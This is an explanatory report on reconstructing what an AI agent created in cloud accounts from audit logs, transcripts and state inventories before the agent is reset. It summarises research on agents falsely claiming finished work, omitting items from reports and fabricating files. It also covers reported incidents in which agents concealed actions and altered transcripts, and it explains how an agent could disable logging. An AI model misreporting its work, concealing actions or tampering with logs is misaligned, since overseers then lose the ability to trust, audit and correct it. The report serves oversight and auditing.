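# Reconstructing what an AI agent created from independent audit logs

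## What an agent leaves behind and which records show it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads a task, calls a tool such as a command line or a web service, reads the result and makes the next call. To let an agent work on their systems, companies give it credentials, often for an account with a cloud provider, which rents out computers and storage over the internet. With those credentials the agent can start servers, create user accounts and keys, and schedule programs to run later. Many of these remain after the agent stops. Anyone who wants to know what it created has to ask the agent or check records that other systems kept while it worked.

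### What a reset clears

The person or organisation running an agent (its operator) resets it by ending the run and clearing its context (the text the model works from) and any memory it carries between tasks, so a fresh instance starts with none of that history. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a hosting service for agents, AgentCore Runtime, that gives each session its own microVM, a small virtual machine with separate memory and files. When the session completes, the service terminates the microVM and wipes its memory, according to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*.

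Even there, some of the agent's own state can survive. AWS tells developers to put any context that has to last in a memory service, which the operator has to clear separately. Other platforms keep more by design. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft's hosted agents on Azure Foundry have persistent home directories, which the platform restores when a session resumes after an idle period or a restart, so stopping such an agent does not reset it.

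Resetting an agent does not affect what it created elsewhere. A server it rented keeps running and is still billed, and anyone with a copy of a key it issued can still access the account. The new instance has no record of either in its context, so it may build duplicates or delete something a colleague depends on. The operator also can't ask the old instance about its work once its context is gone. These are reasons to list the agent's creations before the reset.

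### Five kinds of leftovers

An agent's footprint is everything it created or changed outside its own context that still exists. Suppose a company asks an agent to test how its website handles heavy traffic. The agent rents a virtual server, which is a cloud resource, to generate the traffic. It creates an access key so that the server can read the site's configuration, and this key belongs under identities and credentials. On the server, it adds a line to cron, the standard Linux scheduler, to repeat the test every night at 2 a.m., which belongs under processes and scheduled jobs on machines. It saves the results in the team's shared storage folder, so the results file is an object in a shared service. Finally, it signs the company up for a free trial with a monitoring firm, which creates an account with an outside party.

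The sorting matters because removing one of the five doesn't always remove the others. Deleting the server also deletes the cron line but leaves the key in place. The results file is stored among files that other people put there, and the account at the monitoring firm can't be closed through the cloud provider.

Changes matter as well as creations, because a count of resources won't show that an agent widened an existing role's permissions. On credentials, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that some agents outlive the user session that authorised them, and ask organisations to decide in advance whether the credentials then expire, transfer or need fresh authorisation.

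### Six records

The agent can write a self-report, either as a closing summary or as a list of resources that it updates as it goes. It often leaves the report in the conversation or working directory that the reset will clear.

The harness is the software that runs the agent's loop and passes calls and results between the model and its tools, and it can keep a transcript of them. In Managed Agents, a hosted service from the AI developer Anthropic, the harness runs apart from the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's code executes. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the transcript there as an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result. Anthropic stores this log outside both the sandbox and the model's context. In the earlier design, the agent ran in the same container as its code, so the run was lost if the container failed.

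A cloud audit trail is the provider's record of calls to its own interfaces. On AWS, the CloudTrail service writes this record. According to AWS, each event contains who made the request, the service and action, the parameters, and what the service returned. Every account automatically gets a history of the past 90 days of these events for each region. To keep a longer record, a customer sets up a "trail", which copies events into the customer's own storage.

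What goes into that record depends on the type of call. A management event creates, changes or deletes a resource, while a data event reads or writes a resource's contents. By default, trails log management events but not data events, according to AWS's *CloudTrail concepts*. In the traffic test, the default log would therefore include the creation of the server and the key, but nothing about the results file. Google makes nearly the same distinction. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* lists creating a sandbox or a schedule under a log that customers cannot disable, and executing something inside the sandbox under one that they have to turn on.

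Some companies route an agent's requests to tools and services through an intermediary called an API gateway. The gateway logs this traffic, and the company that runs it decides where to store the log. This log is the most likely place to find a record of the sign-up with the monitoring firm, if the agent used the gateway to sign up. AWS classes activity on its own agent gateways as data events, so CloudTrail does not record it unless the customer turns that logging on.

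Process accounting records activity inside a machine. Each time a program ends, the kernel (the core of the operating system) appends a record to a file on that machine. The Linux man-pages entry *acct(5)* lists the fields, which include the user ID, start time, elapsed time and command name, but not the command's arguments. A reviewer can therefore learn from these records that someone ran a file-transfer program, but not what it transferred.

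Finally, a state inventory is a list of what exists now. According to AWS, its inventory service, AWS Config, builds one by calling the interfaces that describe or list each resource, then delivers the results to storage the customer chooses. Google's Cloud Asset Inventory is similar and keeps up to 35 days of changes, according to Google Cloud. On a single machine, the list of running processes and the scheduler's tables serve the same purpose.

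### Events and state

The audit trail, the gateway log and process accounting record events, while an inventory records state. AWS's *Amazon Config FAQs* illustrates the difference with two questions a customer might ask. The customer would use the inventory to answer "What did my Amazon Web Services resource look like?" and the audit trail to answer "Who made an API call to modify this resource?"

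For the rented server, the log contains the call that created it, with the caller and the time. To infer from the log whether the server still exists, a reviewer has to search for every later call that could have deleted it and trust that the log would contain such a call. The inventory shows directly whether the server exists, but it tends to omit who created it. The sample entry for a virtual machine in Google Cloud's documentation has dozens of fields, including the creation time, the disks, the network address and the status "RUNNING", but none names the creator. One field names a service account, which is the identity under which software on the machine acts. Whoever created the machine may have used a different one.

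The gap is worse inside a machine. The kernel writes a process's accounting record only when the process terminates, according to Linux man-pages' *acct(2)*. The file therefore omits a leftover traffic generator that is still running but includes every short command that finished weeks ago. The list of running processes shows the generator and the user it runs as, but this doesn't establish who started it if several users share that login.

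So a reviewer wants both sorts of record and some way to join them. AWS Config does part of the joining, because its entries can include the identifiers of related CloudTrail events, but some links are missing. When a resource changes several times within a few minutes, AWS records only the final configuration and lists only the latest change with it. Changes that the service finds by periodic scanning have no related event listed. AWS also notes that the inventory's console links to a matching event only if it occurred in the last 90 days. A forgotten server can easily last longer than that. After four months, the inventory still lists the server, but the default history no longer contains the call that created it, so only a customer who set up a trail before the server was created can still look up the caller.

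### Three tests of independence

A reviewer who suspects that the agent made a mistake or misreported something needs a record that the same fault could not have corrupted. A record qualifies if the agent does not write it, cannot edit or stop it, and does not supply the facts in it.

| Record | Authorship | Control | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Harness transcript | Passes | Depends on where the harness stores it | Mixed |
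| Cloud audit trail | Passes | Default history passes; the customer's copies depend on the agent's permissions | Passes, except for names and other parameters |
| API gateway log | Passes | Passes if the agent cannot administer the gateway | Passes for time and response; the request is the agent's |
| Process accounting | Passes | Fails if the agent has administrator rights on the machine | Passes, except for the command name |
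| State inventory | Passes | Depends on the agent's permissions | Passes, except for names and labels |

A self-report that fails all three tests may still be true, but a reviewer cannot detect an omission from the report alone.

An agent's control over a record depends at least as much on the agent's permissions as on the type of record. An agent that holds a customer's administrator rights can stop or delete the customer's CloudTrail trail. AWS says the 90-day history keeps collecting regardless, and because changes to logging are themselves management events, that history should contain the agent's call to stop the trail. Process accounting has no equivalent history that keeps running. Any process with the right privilege can switch it off with a single system call, and the file is on the machine that the agent is using. An agent that rents its own server will normally have full administrator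 rights there, so its process accounting is reliable only if the agent doesn't tamper with it or the operator copies the records elsewhere as they appear.

In the Singapore report's discussion of auditability, Bengio and colleagues say that authorised parties should be able to reconstruct an agent's actions after the run, and that the deployer should protect the logs and make any tampering evident. They also cite Google's warning that the logs themselves need securing, since they can contain sensitive inputs and parameters. An agent that can read its own logs may find credentials in them.

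No record fully passes the content test, because each one describes the agent's own action and includes details the agent chose. An agent that creates a server chooses its name, and CloudTrail stores that name among the parameters. If the agent names the server "payroll-backup", the log and the inventory will both show that name, whatever the server does. The provider supplies the caller's identity, the time and whether the call succeeded. These facts matter most for listing what the agent left behind, so the audit trail does well on this test in practice, but its descriptions of what things are for deserve much less trust.

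The harness transcript is the middle case. It passes on authorship because the harness writes it. On control, Anthropic's separate session log passes as long as the agent holds no credentials for where it is stored, but a transcript in an ordinary file that the agent can reach from its command line fails. On content, the transcript is better than a summary because it holds the exact command the agent issued and the exact output that came back, but it can still be incomplete or misleading. One command can run a script that creates ten resources and names none of them, and the output is whatever the script printed. A line reading "3 servers created" might come from the cloud provider's tool or from a script the agent wrote. The transcript is therefore good evidence of what the agent tried to do, but weaker evidence of what happened as a result.

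Before a reset, an operator who needs a list of what the agent created can rely on the agent's own report or rebuild the inventory from logs that the agent neither writes nor controls. Alternatively, the operator can confine each run before the agent starts, for instance in an account that will be deleted afterwards, so that there is little to rebuild.

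## The case for the agent's own report, and how accurate such reports are

Asking the agent takes the least effort of these options. The operator adds one instruction at the end of the run and gets a list within a minute or so, with no logging set up beforehand. The list can also cover everything the agent touched, while an audit trail covers one provider and process accounting one machine.

The better argument for asking the agent is that it has information the other records lack. In the traffic test, someone deciding whether to delete the access key needs to know that the nightly test uses it to read the site's configuration and will fail without it. The agent had this information when it made the key. A reviewer could work it out from log entries showing the key's later use, but would first have to find them among everyone else's. Purpose is harder still to reconstruct. The cron line is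 part of what the team wanted if they asked for a test every night until the product launch, but it's a leftover if they asked for one test, and the provider's log is the same in both cases.

The agent may also be the only practical source on outside accounts. If it signed up with the monitoring firm without going through the gateway, the harness transcript probably contains the sign-up, but a reviewer would have to know to look for it among thousands of lines. One line in the agent's report giving the firm's name and the email address used is enough to start closing the account.

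An agent's report can be useful even if it contains errors, but omissions do more harm than false entries. Someone who looks for a listed server that doesn't exist will find nothing and cross it off, whereas nobody will look for a server the agent left out, so it will keep running. Completeness therefore matters most in an inventory, yet most of the published measurements count false claims.

### Three grades of report

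The simplest report is a summary that the agent writes after finishing the task, based on whatever its context still contains. This takes no preparation, but if the agent crashes or hits a spending limit partway through, there is no summary.

A running list is better, particularly if the agent writes each entry before it makes the call that creates the item. Databases use the same technique, called write-ahead logging, to recover from power failures. If the agent creates a server first and the run stops before it writes the entry, the server exists but is missing from the list. If the agent writes the entry first, a crash before the call leaves an entry for a server that doesn't exist, and a crash during the call leaves an entry for one that might. A reviewer can settle either case by looking the server up, so a possible false entry is a less serious error than a possible omission.

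For this to work, the entry has to contain something a reviewer can search for. The provider issues a server's identifier only when the call succeeds, so the agent should choose a distinctive name and record it before the call, then add the identifier when it arrives. An AWS access key has no name, so its entry should give the user account that the key belongs to. If a call times out and the agent retries, it may create two servers, so it should record each attempt separately. The agent also has to keep the list where neither the crash nor the reset can erase it, such as in a storage folder outside its own machine.

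The most reliable version comes from infrastructure-as-code tools, the best known of which is Terraform. The agent describes the resources it wants in a text file. The tool compares this description with its record of what it has already created, makes the necessary calls to the provider, and saves the returned identifiers in a state file, so the agent doesn't have to remember to record each resource. The state file also lists which resources depend on which, and a single command can delete every resource it lists.

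A state file is closer to a self-report than to an independent log, because the agent decides which resources to create through the tool. A key it creates with a direct command never enters the file, and an agent with write access can edit the entries. A state file also protects slightly less well against crashes than a list written in advance. The tool saves a resource's identifier after the provider returns it, so a crash in between can leave a resource that the file doesn't list. The text file describing the intended resources makes up for much of this weakness if someone has kept a copy.

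### How often agents claim work they did not do

Researchers have mostly measured ordinary closing messages, which are summaries from memory. One small experiment gave a very bad result. A researcher working alone had a browser agent attempt four tasks on web pages, 20 times each with two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b. The researcher set a success condition for each task before the run and hid it from the agent. For a login, for example, the page had to contain a "Logout" link afterwards. When the agent stopped, the test software checked the page against the condition and stored the agent's claim separately, so the claim could not affect the result.

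In 91 of the 160 runs, the agent reported that it had done the task when it had not. It never reported a failure, though five other runs reached the step limit before the agent came to any conclusion. Both models completed the login task every time, so all 91 false reports came from the other three tasks.

This result may not generalise. Nobody else has reproduced the experiment, its author found five measurement errors in the software along the way, and both models are well below the current frontier. Mistral Small also reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs when the researcher deliberately cut off the session in the middle of a login, although it had missed less obvious failures in the main experiment.

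In larger samples, agents often admit that they failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs in which software checks the final state of a database. Agents claimed success in 36% of these runs and admitted failure in 44%, and the rest were ambiguous. The rate of false success claims ranged from 13% of failed runs for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, and was around 30 to 35% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5.

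False claims made up 45% of failures in the airline jobs and 48% in the retail jobs, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Agents may misreport less when the other party can check, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one domain allowed such checks, and it contained just 15 false claims.

Advani tested whether five models, none of them from the latest generation, could catch an agent's false claims by reading the conversation. None did much better than chance, and they tended to take confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished.

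Newer models have done badly on a task that is closer to an inventory because it asks for complete coverage. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service. They counted a file as read if the transcript contained even one line found only in that file. Agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs, although the files fitted within every model's context window.

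A judge model then compared each agent's report with the list of unread files. In 409 of the 774 incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything. In another 213 it didn't mention the unread files, and in the remaining 152 it admitted that it hadn't read them all. The table gives the counts for the eight proprietary models. Each had 100 runs except Gemini, which had 40 because it refused three of the five jobs.

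| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap | Share misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 28 | 46 | 8 | 90% |
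| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review also did worse work, missing 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. But the rates apply to demanding jobs, because the team built larger and more complex file collections when simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The team developed these collections mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

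A developer's own figures can look much better. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, cites Anthropic's system card (the testing document published with a model) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and gives a rate of dishonest coding summaries of 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet in the file-review test, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs. The two tests measure different things, so an operator shouldn't assume that a low rate on one kind of task will hold for another.

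Agents' reports on everyday programming are wrong less often than those on the hard benchmarks, but errors are still common. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while working with agents. They checked each report against the conversation and tool records before it, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%).

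The kind of error agents make matters for an inventory. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded were wrong. In 69% of them, the agent overstated what its work had achieved, for instance by saying that a fix worked. Only 4% misreported whether or when an action happened, or what it changed. On this evidence, an agent that lists an access key has usually made one, but its claim that "everything works" deserves less trust.

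Another 7% credited real work to the wrong object or version. One agent reported a production service as "deployed and healthy" when the health check referred to the previous version and the new one had not started. A similar mistake in an inventory would list a real key under the wrong account, and a reviewer who looked there and found nothing might cross the key off the list.

This sample is biased, however, because it contains only errors that a user noticed. A developer soon notices when a fix doesn't work, but a forgotten access key causes no visible trouble, so nobody challenges the report that left it out. The larger dataset in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit. It contains 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did, drawn from 20,574 coding sessions. Inaccurate self-reporting featured in 23% of these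 episodes, and its share grew over time even as the overall rate of such episodes fell. The two findings overlap, since Yang and colleagues drew their challenged claims from the episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled.

### What the summaries leave out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) directly measured how much agents leave out of their reports, again using sessions from SWE-chat. The researchers matched each claim in an agent's final message to the tool calls in the session. Across 5,115 sessions, the average report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. When a model was given only the report and asked to reconstruct the types of action in the session, its reconstruction scored 0.2 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

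The 9.4% figure is less bad for inventories than it sounds, because many actions in a coding session, such as opening a file or running a search, leave nothing behind. An agent could report every lasting change and still score badly because it omitted those actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted tool calls without separating out servers, keys or scheduled jobs, so their result doesn't give the share of lasting changes that a report would miss.

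Agents normally finish with a short report. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions. This is a reason not to treat a smooth run as a sign of a complete report.

These were also ordinary closing messages, and nobody had asked for an inventory. Asking for one should help, but the file-review test suggests that isn't enough. Smyth and colleagues asked the agents to report how they had scoped their reviews, and 80% of the incomplete reviews were still misleading.

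### Four causes, and what a better list fixes

An agent can misreport what it created because it forgot something, reported planned work as done, never knew what a command did, or is hiding something. A better list format prevents most of the forgetting and much of the confusion between planned and finished work, but it does little about unknown side effects and nothing about concealment.

Forgetting is a risk in any long run. When the conversation approaches the model's context limit, many harnesses compact it by replacing the older parts with a short summary. If that summary leaves out an access key from step 40, the agent can't recall the key at step 400. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of false beliefs in agents, includes coding agents that forget earlier actions over long runs. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in business software, separates forgetting something that exists from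 inventing something that doesn't. A list kept outside the model's context helps only with forgetting. The key's entry survives compaction and reaches the final report, provided the agent copies the report from the list instead of rewriting it from memory.

Agents also sometimes report things they planned but did not do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared 2,327 reports with both the agent's stated plan and its actual calls. Where the agent had followed its plan, the report matched the calls. The further the agent departed from its plan, the more the report resembled the plan rather than the calls (correlation 0.55). In one session the agent reported "Created PR #117", meaning a request to merge its code, but the log contained no command that would create one. The researchers compared broad types of action, such as reading and writing, and drew no conclusion about whether the agents meant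 to mislead.

A list written in advance can make this error worse, because each entry starts as something the agent intends to create. If the agent writes "access key for load test" and then finds another way to read the configuration, the list contains a key that never existed. To prevent this, each entry can record the planned creation and then, as confirmation, the identifier that the provider returned. A reviewer can then treat an entry without an identifier as unconfirmed. The agent could still make up an identifier, which *Agent-Diff* treats as a separate category of error, so someone should look the identifiers up. An infrastructure-as-code tool mostly avoids this problem because it takes the identifier from the provider's response.

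Side effects are harder to report, because an agent can't list what it doesn't know about. On most clouds, a customer can create a group that automatically starts and replaces servers as traffic changes. The agent creates the group with one call. Its report and a state file both include the group, but not the servers the group starts later. Scripts cause the same problem when they create resources without printing their names.

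In separate tests by the researcher behind the 160 runs, an agent using an older model, Llama-3.3-70B, misjudged the effect of its own action. The agent logged in to a website and correctly took the "Logout" link as proof of success. It then clicked the link, which logged it out, and in its final report it cited the "Login" link that had reappeared as evidence that it was logged in. No error message appeared at any point.

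An agent knows even less about what was created when it delegates. Some agents hand parts of a job to subagents, which are model instances with their own contexts, and the main agent then reports on work it didn't do. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Opus 5 that the model may pass on subagents' claims without verifying them, as Smyth and colleagues note. When they required six models to delegate, the agents read more of the files, but 83% to 100% of each model's incomplete reviews still didn't disclose that they were incomplete. If each subagent entered its own creations in a shared list, the main agent wouldn't have to reconstruct them, but the list wouldn't show what a subagent's script did without the subagent seeing it.

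The agent can catch many side effects by querying the provider after each step and listing whatever is new. But the useful information then comes from a state inventory, and the operator could run the same query without the agent.

### Pressure to look finished, and concealment

Much of the overclaiming in these studies doesn't clearly fit any of the four causes. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to have finished the task. If a grader sees only the final message, an agent that admits to skipping ten files may score lower than one that claims to have read them all. They did not test this explanation, but they cite OpenAI, which attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after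 that change and still falsely claimed a full review in 48% of their incomplete runs.

The same pressure could easily affect an inventory, because a list that ends with "nothing else remains" looks more finished than one that ends with "I did not check what the install script created". An operator can counter this by requiring an entry for what the agent did not check, which makes an honest answer easier to give but doesn't guarantee one.

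Some transcripts contain clear signs that the agent had noticed the failure. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents working with broken tools or missing files. Their logs contain lines such as "No results found!", followed by a confident answer with no valid source. In the most severe cases, the agent wrote an entire document, such as a medical record, saved it under the requested filename and used it as if it had downloaded it. An inventory based on that agent's report would list the file as a download.

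*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, contains 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25, the agent went beyond its task and took some step to conceal this or avoid detection, and in five the agent's steps could have fooled the user even on closer review.

These numbers can't give a rate of deception, because METR selected the cases. It took 18 from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting from a larger set that included more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic system cards, and companies supplied two anonymously. A developer that publishes more about its models' misbehaviour will have more entries. The collection does show that concealment happens outside tests designed to provoke it, because METR excluded such tests.

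No list format prevents an agent from deliberately leaving something out. The agent can skip the entry, or create the resource with a direct command that bypasses the infrastructure-as-code tool. An operator can block such commands by giving only the tool permission to create resources. This works only as long as the agent can't change those permissions or use the tool's credentials itself.

The harness transcript is the natural place to check a suspicious report. It would have been enough in METR's 44 cases, because none of those agents had effectively erased evidence from a transcript or log. Later evidence is less reassuring. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied transcripts from the July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.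 The three investigators, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had altered some parts of the transcript.

All the alterations the investigators saw were small. When the agents gave a reason for wanting to tamper with transcripts, it was to fool an automated scorer, and the investigators saw no case aimed at human reviewers. By the end of the study period, the agents had not found a way to change earlier entries. Still, a reviewer who suspects concealment can no longer assume that every command in a transcript is the one that ran, and should check the transcript against the records of the system that received the command.

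## The case for rebuilding the inventory from independent logs

To rent a server, an agent has to send a signed request to the cloud provider's interface. The provider checks the signature, starts the server and records the call, and nothing the agent writes afterwards changes that record. This is the main argument for building the inventory from the provider's log and using the agent's report only as a check on it.

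The log avoids most of the errors that affect an agent's own reports. It still contains the call that created an access key the agent has since forgotten, and it contains no successful call for a server the agent only planned. A script that prints nothing about what it creates still has to create it through the provider. To hide a resource, an agent has to get around the logging or tamper with it, which an operator can make much harder than leaving a line out of a list.

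Still, the log mixes the agent's calls with everyone else's, and it omits some of what the agent created. Turning it into an inventory takes several steps and requires other records.

### What a record has to contain

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on an agent's action. The auditor must be able to recover the action, its context, whether it complied with policy, and who was responsible, and must be able to trust that nobody has altered the record. An inventory depends least on the policy condition, because a forgotten server belongs on the list whether or not a rule allowed it. Context sometimes helps, for example when a timeout and a retry explain two identical servers.

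For the first condition, Nian and colleagues define two measures. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. To calculate record fidelity, the auditor lists the minimum fields needed to reconstruct the effect of each recorded action, finds the share of those fields that the record contains, and averages that share across all recorded actions.

Suppose an inventory needs four fields for each creation: the caller, the type of call, whether it succeeded, and the identifier of the new item. A log that includes every creation but always lacks the identifier has a coverage of 1 and a fidelity of 0.75. Despite these good scores, the log is nearly useless here because the reviewer can't look up any of the items. Similarly, Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, nobody can decide from the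 record whether the agent complied, however many events it contains.

An audit log can omit the identifiers of resources an agent created. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, CloudTrail normally leaves out a record's entire response section if that section exceeds 100 KB. The response usually contains the identifiers of new resources, and a call that creates many resources is more likely to exceed the limit.

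Later analysis cannot restore a field that the log never captured and that left no trace elsewhere. Nian and colleagues tested a way to recover some information without logs by embedding a statistical signal in the text that each agent generates. The signal can show which agent wrote which passage, but it does not help find a server.

Their framework is more useful as a checklist than as evidence that reconstruction works. All their experiments use tools they developed, and they acknowledge that they have not fully audited any deployed system.

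### The seven steps

1. List the credentials that the operator issued to the run.
2. Add every identity or credential that those created or assumed, and repeat until a pass adds none.
3. Collect all successful calls by that set that created or changed something.
4. Subtract the items that have a logged deletion.
5. Match the remainder to a state inventory.
6. Add gateway logs for tools outside the cloud and host records for processes.
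7. Compare the result with the agent's self-report.

The table shows part of a CloudTrail record from when the agent in the traffic test rents its server. The field names are AWS's and the values are invented.

| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| `accessKeyId` | ASIA-EXAMPLE-1 | Steps 1 to 3: which credential signed the call |
| `principalId` | AROA-EXAMPLE:run-0412 | Steps 2 and 3: the role and session, in case the key is missing |
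| `sourceIdentity` | run-0412 | Step 2: who was behind the first role in a chain |
| `eventName` | RunInstances | Steps 3 and 4: whether the call creates, changes or deletes |
| `readOnly` | false | Step 3: excludes calls that only look things up |
| `errorCode` | absent | Step 3: excludes most failed calls |
| `responseElements` | server i-0example | Steps 3 to 5: the identifier to follow |
| `awsRegion` | us-east-1 | Step 5: where to look for the server |
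| `invokedBy` | absent | Step 5: names the AWS service if a service made the call |
| `eventTime`, `sourceIPAddress` | 09:14 UTC, 192.0.2.10 | Step 6: links the call to gateway and host records |
| `requestParameters` | name "load-generator" | Step 7: matches a report entry that gives only a name |

### Following the agent from one identity to the next

The operator can usually get the first list of credentials from the harness's settings, but the agent may stop using those credentials early in the run. Software on AWS often assumes a role, which means requesting temporary credentials with the role's permissions. Its later calls then appear under the role. AWS describes the identity in those records as "Role identity only (no user)", so a search for the original credentials will miss those calls.

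The record of a role being assumed links the original caller to the temporary key they receive. In AWS's example, a user named John in one account assumes a role called EC2-dev in another. The CloudTrail record shows John as the caller. Its response section contains the name of the new session, "John-EC2-dev", and the identifier of the temporary key, but not the secret part of the key. When John then uses the key, its identifier should appear in the `accessKeyId` field of each call's record, so a reviewer can find those calls by searching that field in later records.

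The reviewer may need to trace credentials through more than one step, because the agent can use its first role to assume a second, or create a user account and issue it a permanent key. Let C₀ be the set of credentials issued to the run. C₁ is C₀ plus every credential that the provider returned in response to a call signed with a member of C₀. The reviewer builds C₂ from C₁ in the same way, and continues until a pass adds no new credentials, which always happens eventually because the log is finite. The final set is called the closure.

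It is easy to break the chain by filtering the log too early. CloudTrail marks role assumptions as read-only because they don't change any resource. Step 3 discards read-only calls, including the role assumptions that step 2 needs, so it has to wait until the closure is complete.

The key's identifier may also be absent or empty for security reasons, according to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*. The reviewer can then use `principalId`, which includes the session name. But the caller chooses that name, so two runs might both use "agent".

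A better fallback is the source identity, a label that an administrator can require whenever someone assumes a role. AWS says the label persists when one role assumes another, and that AWS refuses any request to change it. The security company Red Canary demonstrates this by tracing a call back through a chain of roles to the original user without relying on access keys. For an agent, the harness should assume the first role and set the run's number as the source identity, so the agent never chooses it.

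The closure is still necessary because the source identity belongs to role sessions. If the agent creates a user account with a permanent key, calls made directly with that key have no source identity, so the reviewer has to find the key through the record of its creation.

If the agent attaches a role to a server, programs on the server receive the role's credentials automatically, without the agent assuming the role itself. The reviewer should check the parameters of each launch call for an attached role and add the sessions the server used. For code running in Lambda, AWS's service for running functions without managing servers, AWS says the record can name the function connected with the credentials.

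In each case, the reviewer should add only the session, not the whole role. Colleagues may use the same role, and adding the whole role would put their servers on the agent's list.

If the agent moves into another account, the reviewer needs that account's log too. In AWS's example, a user named John assumes a role in a second account. His own account's log records his user name, but the second account's log identifies him only by account number and an internal identifier. The reviewer can match the two records by their `sharedEventID`, which is the same in both. The calls John later makes with the role are in the second account's log.

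### From calls to things

Once the closure is complete, the reviewer collects the successful calls that created or changed something. A record with an error code is a failed call, but a record without one may also be a failed call, because some services put the error in the response section, according to AWS. The response also normally gives the new item's identifier. If the response is empty, the identifier may be in the request parameters, as it is when someone deletes a storage bucket by name.

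The reviewer should count items rather than calls, because one call can create several. Starting a server, for example, usually creates at least one disk as well. To find out who created a disk, AWS instructs reviewers to search the log for the disk's identifier if someone created it separately, or for the server's identifier if it came with a server.

Changes to things that already existed need their own list. If the agent widened the permissions of an existing role, a search for what the agent created won't find the change, and there is nothing to delete. The reviewer has to compare the role's current settings with those from before the run and decide whether to restore the earlier ones.

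For step 4, the search for deletions should cover all callers, since a colleague may already have removed something the agent made. Deletions should be matched to creations by identifier where possible. An agent that creates "test-1", deletes it and creates "test-1" again has left one item behind, but a reviewer matching by name alone might conclude that the single deletion removed both. Where the name is the only identifier, the reviewer can use the order of the calls to tell whether an item remains.

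The remaining items are only candidates. In step 5, the reviewer checks them against the state inventory, and any missing from it need an explanation. The provider may have removed a disk automatically along with its server, or the reviewer may have looked in the wrong region.

The comparison must also start from the inventory and look for items that date from the run but have no creation call by the agent's identities. An autoscaling group, which adds servers as traffic rises, can create such items. AWS logs the agent's call to configure the group as a management event, but the scaling service then launches each server itself. CloudKeeper, a vendor of cloud-management services, points out that these launches produce the same type of event as a manual launch. The `invokedBy` field distinguishes them by naming the AWS service that made the request.

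To connect the new server to the agent, the reviewer needs to know which group the server belongs to. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling event reference*, the service also sends its own notifications identifying the group and the server, but only on a "best-effort basis". Some may never arrive, so the reviewer should also ask the provider for the group's current members. It helps to treat the group as another identity in the closure and attribute whatever it launches to the run that configured it.

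CloudTrail sometimes delivers records late or corrects earlier ones, and it marks these records with an `addendum` field. A reviewer who queries the log as soon as the agent stops may therefore get incomplete results, and should repeat the query just before the reset.

### Outside the provider's log

The provider's log does not cover the account at the monitoring firm, so step 6 uses the gateway's record. Nian and colleagues describe what a good gateway record can hold, using Aegis, a tool from the same research group. Aegis intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run. For each call, it records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and whether its policy allowed the call. It signs every entry and links it to the one before. The whole check added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

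The full arguments matter most for an inventory. For the sign-up, they would include the firm's web address and the email address the agent used. The policy decision also matters, because Aegis records blocked calls and calls awaiting a person's approval as well as allowed ones. A blocked sign-up created nothing, so it shouldn't go in the inventory.

Aegis identifies the session and the component that made the call, but not the whole chain of agents that may have delegated the work. If a subagent signed up for the trial, the reviewer may have to use the harness transcript to connect that subagent to the main agent.

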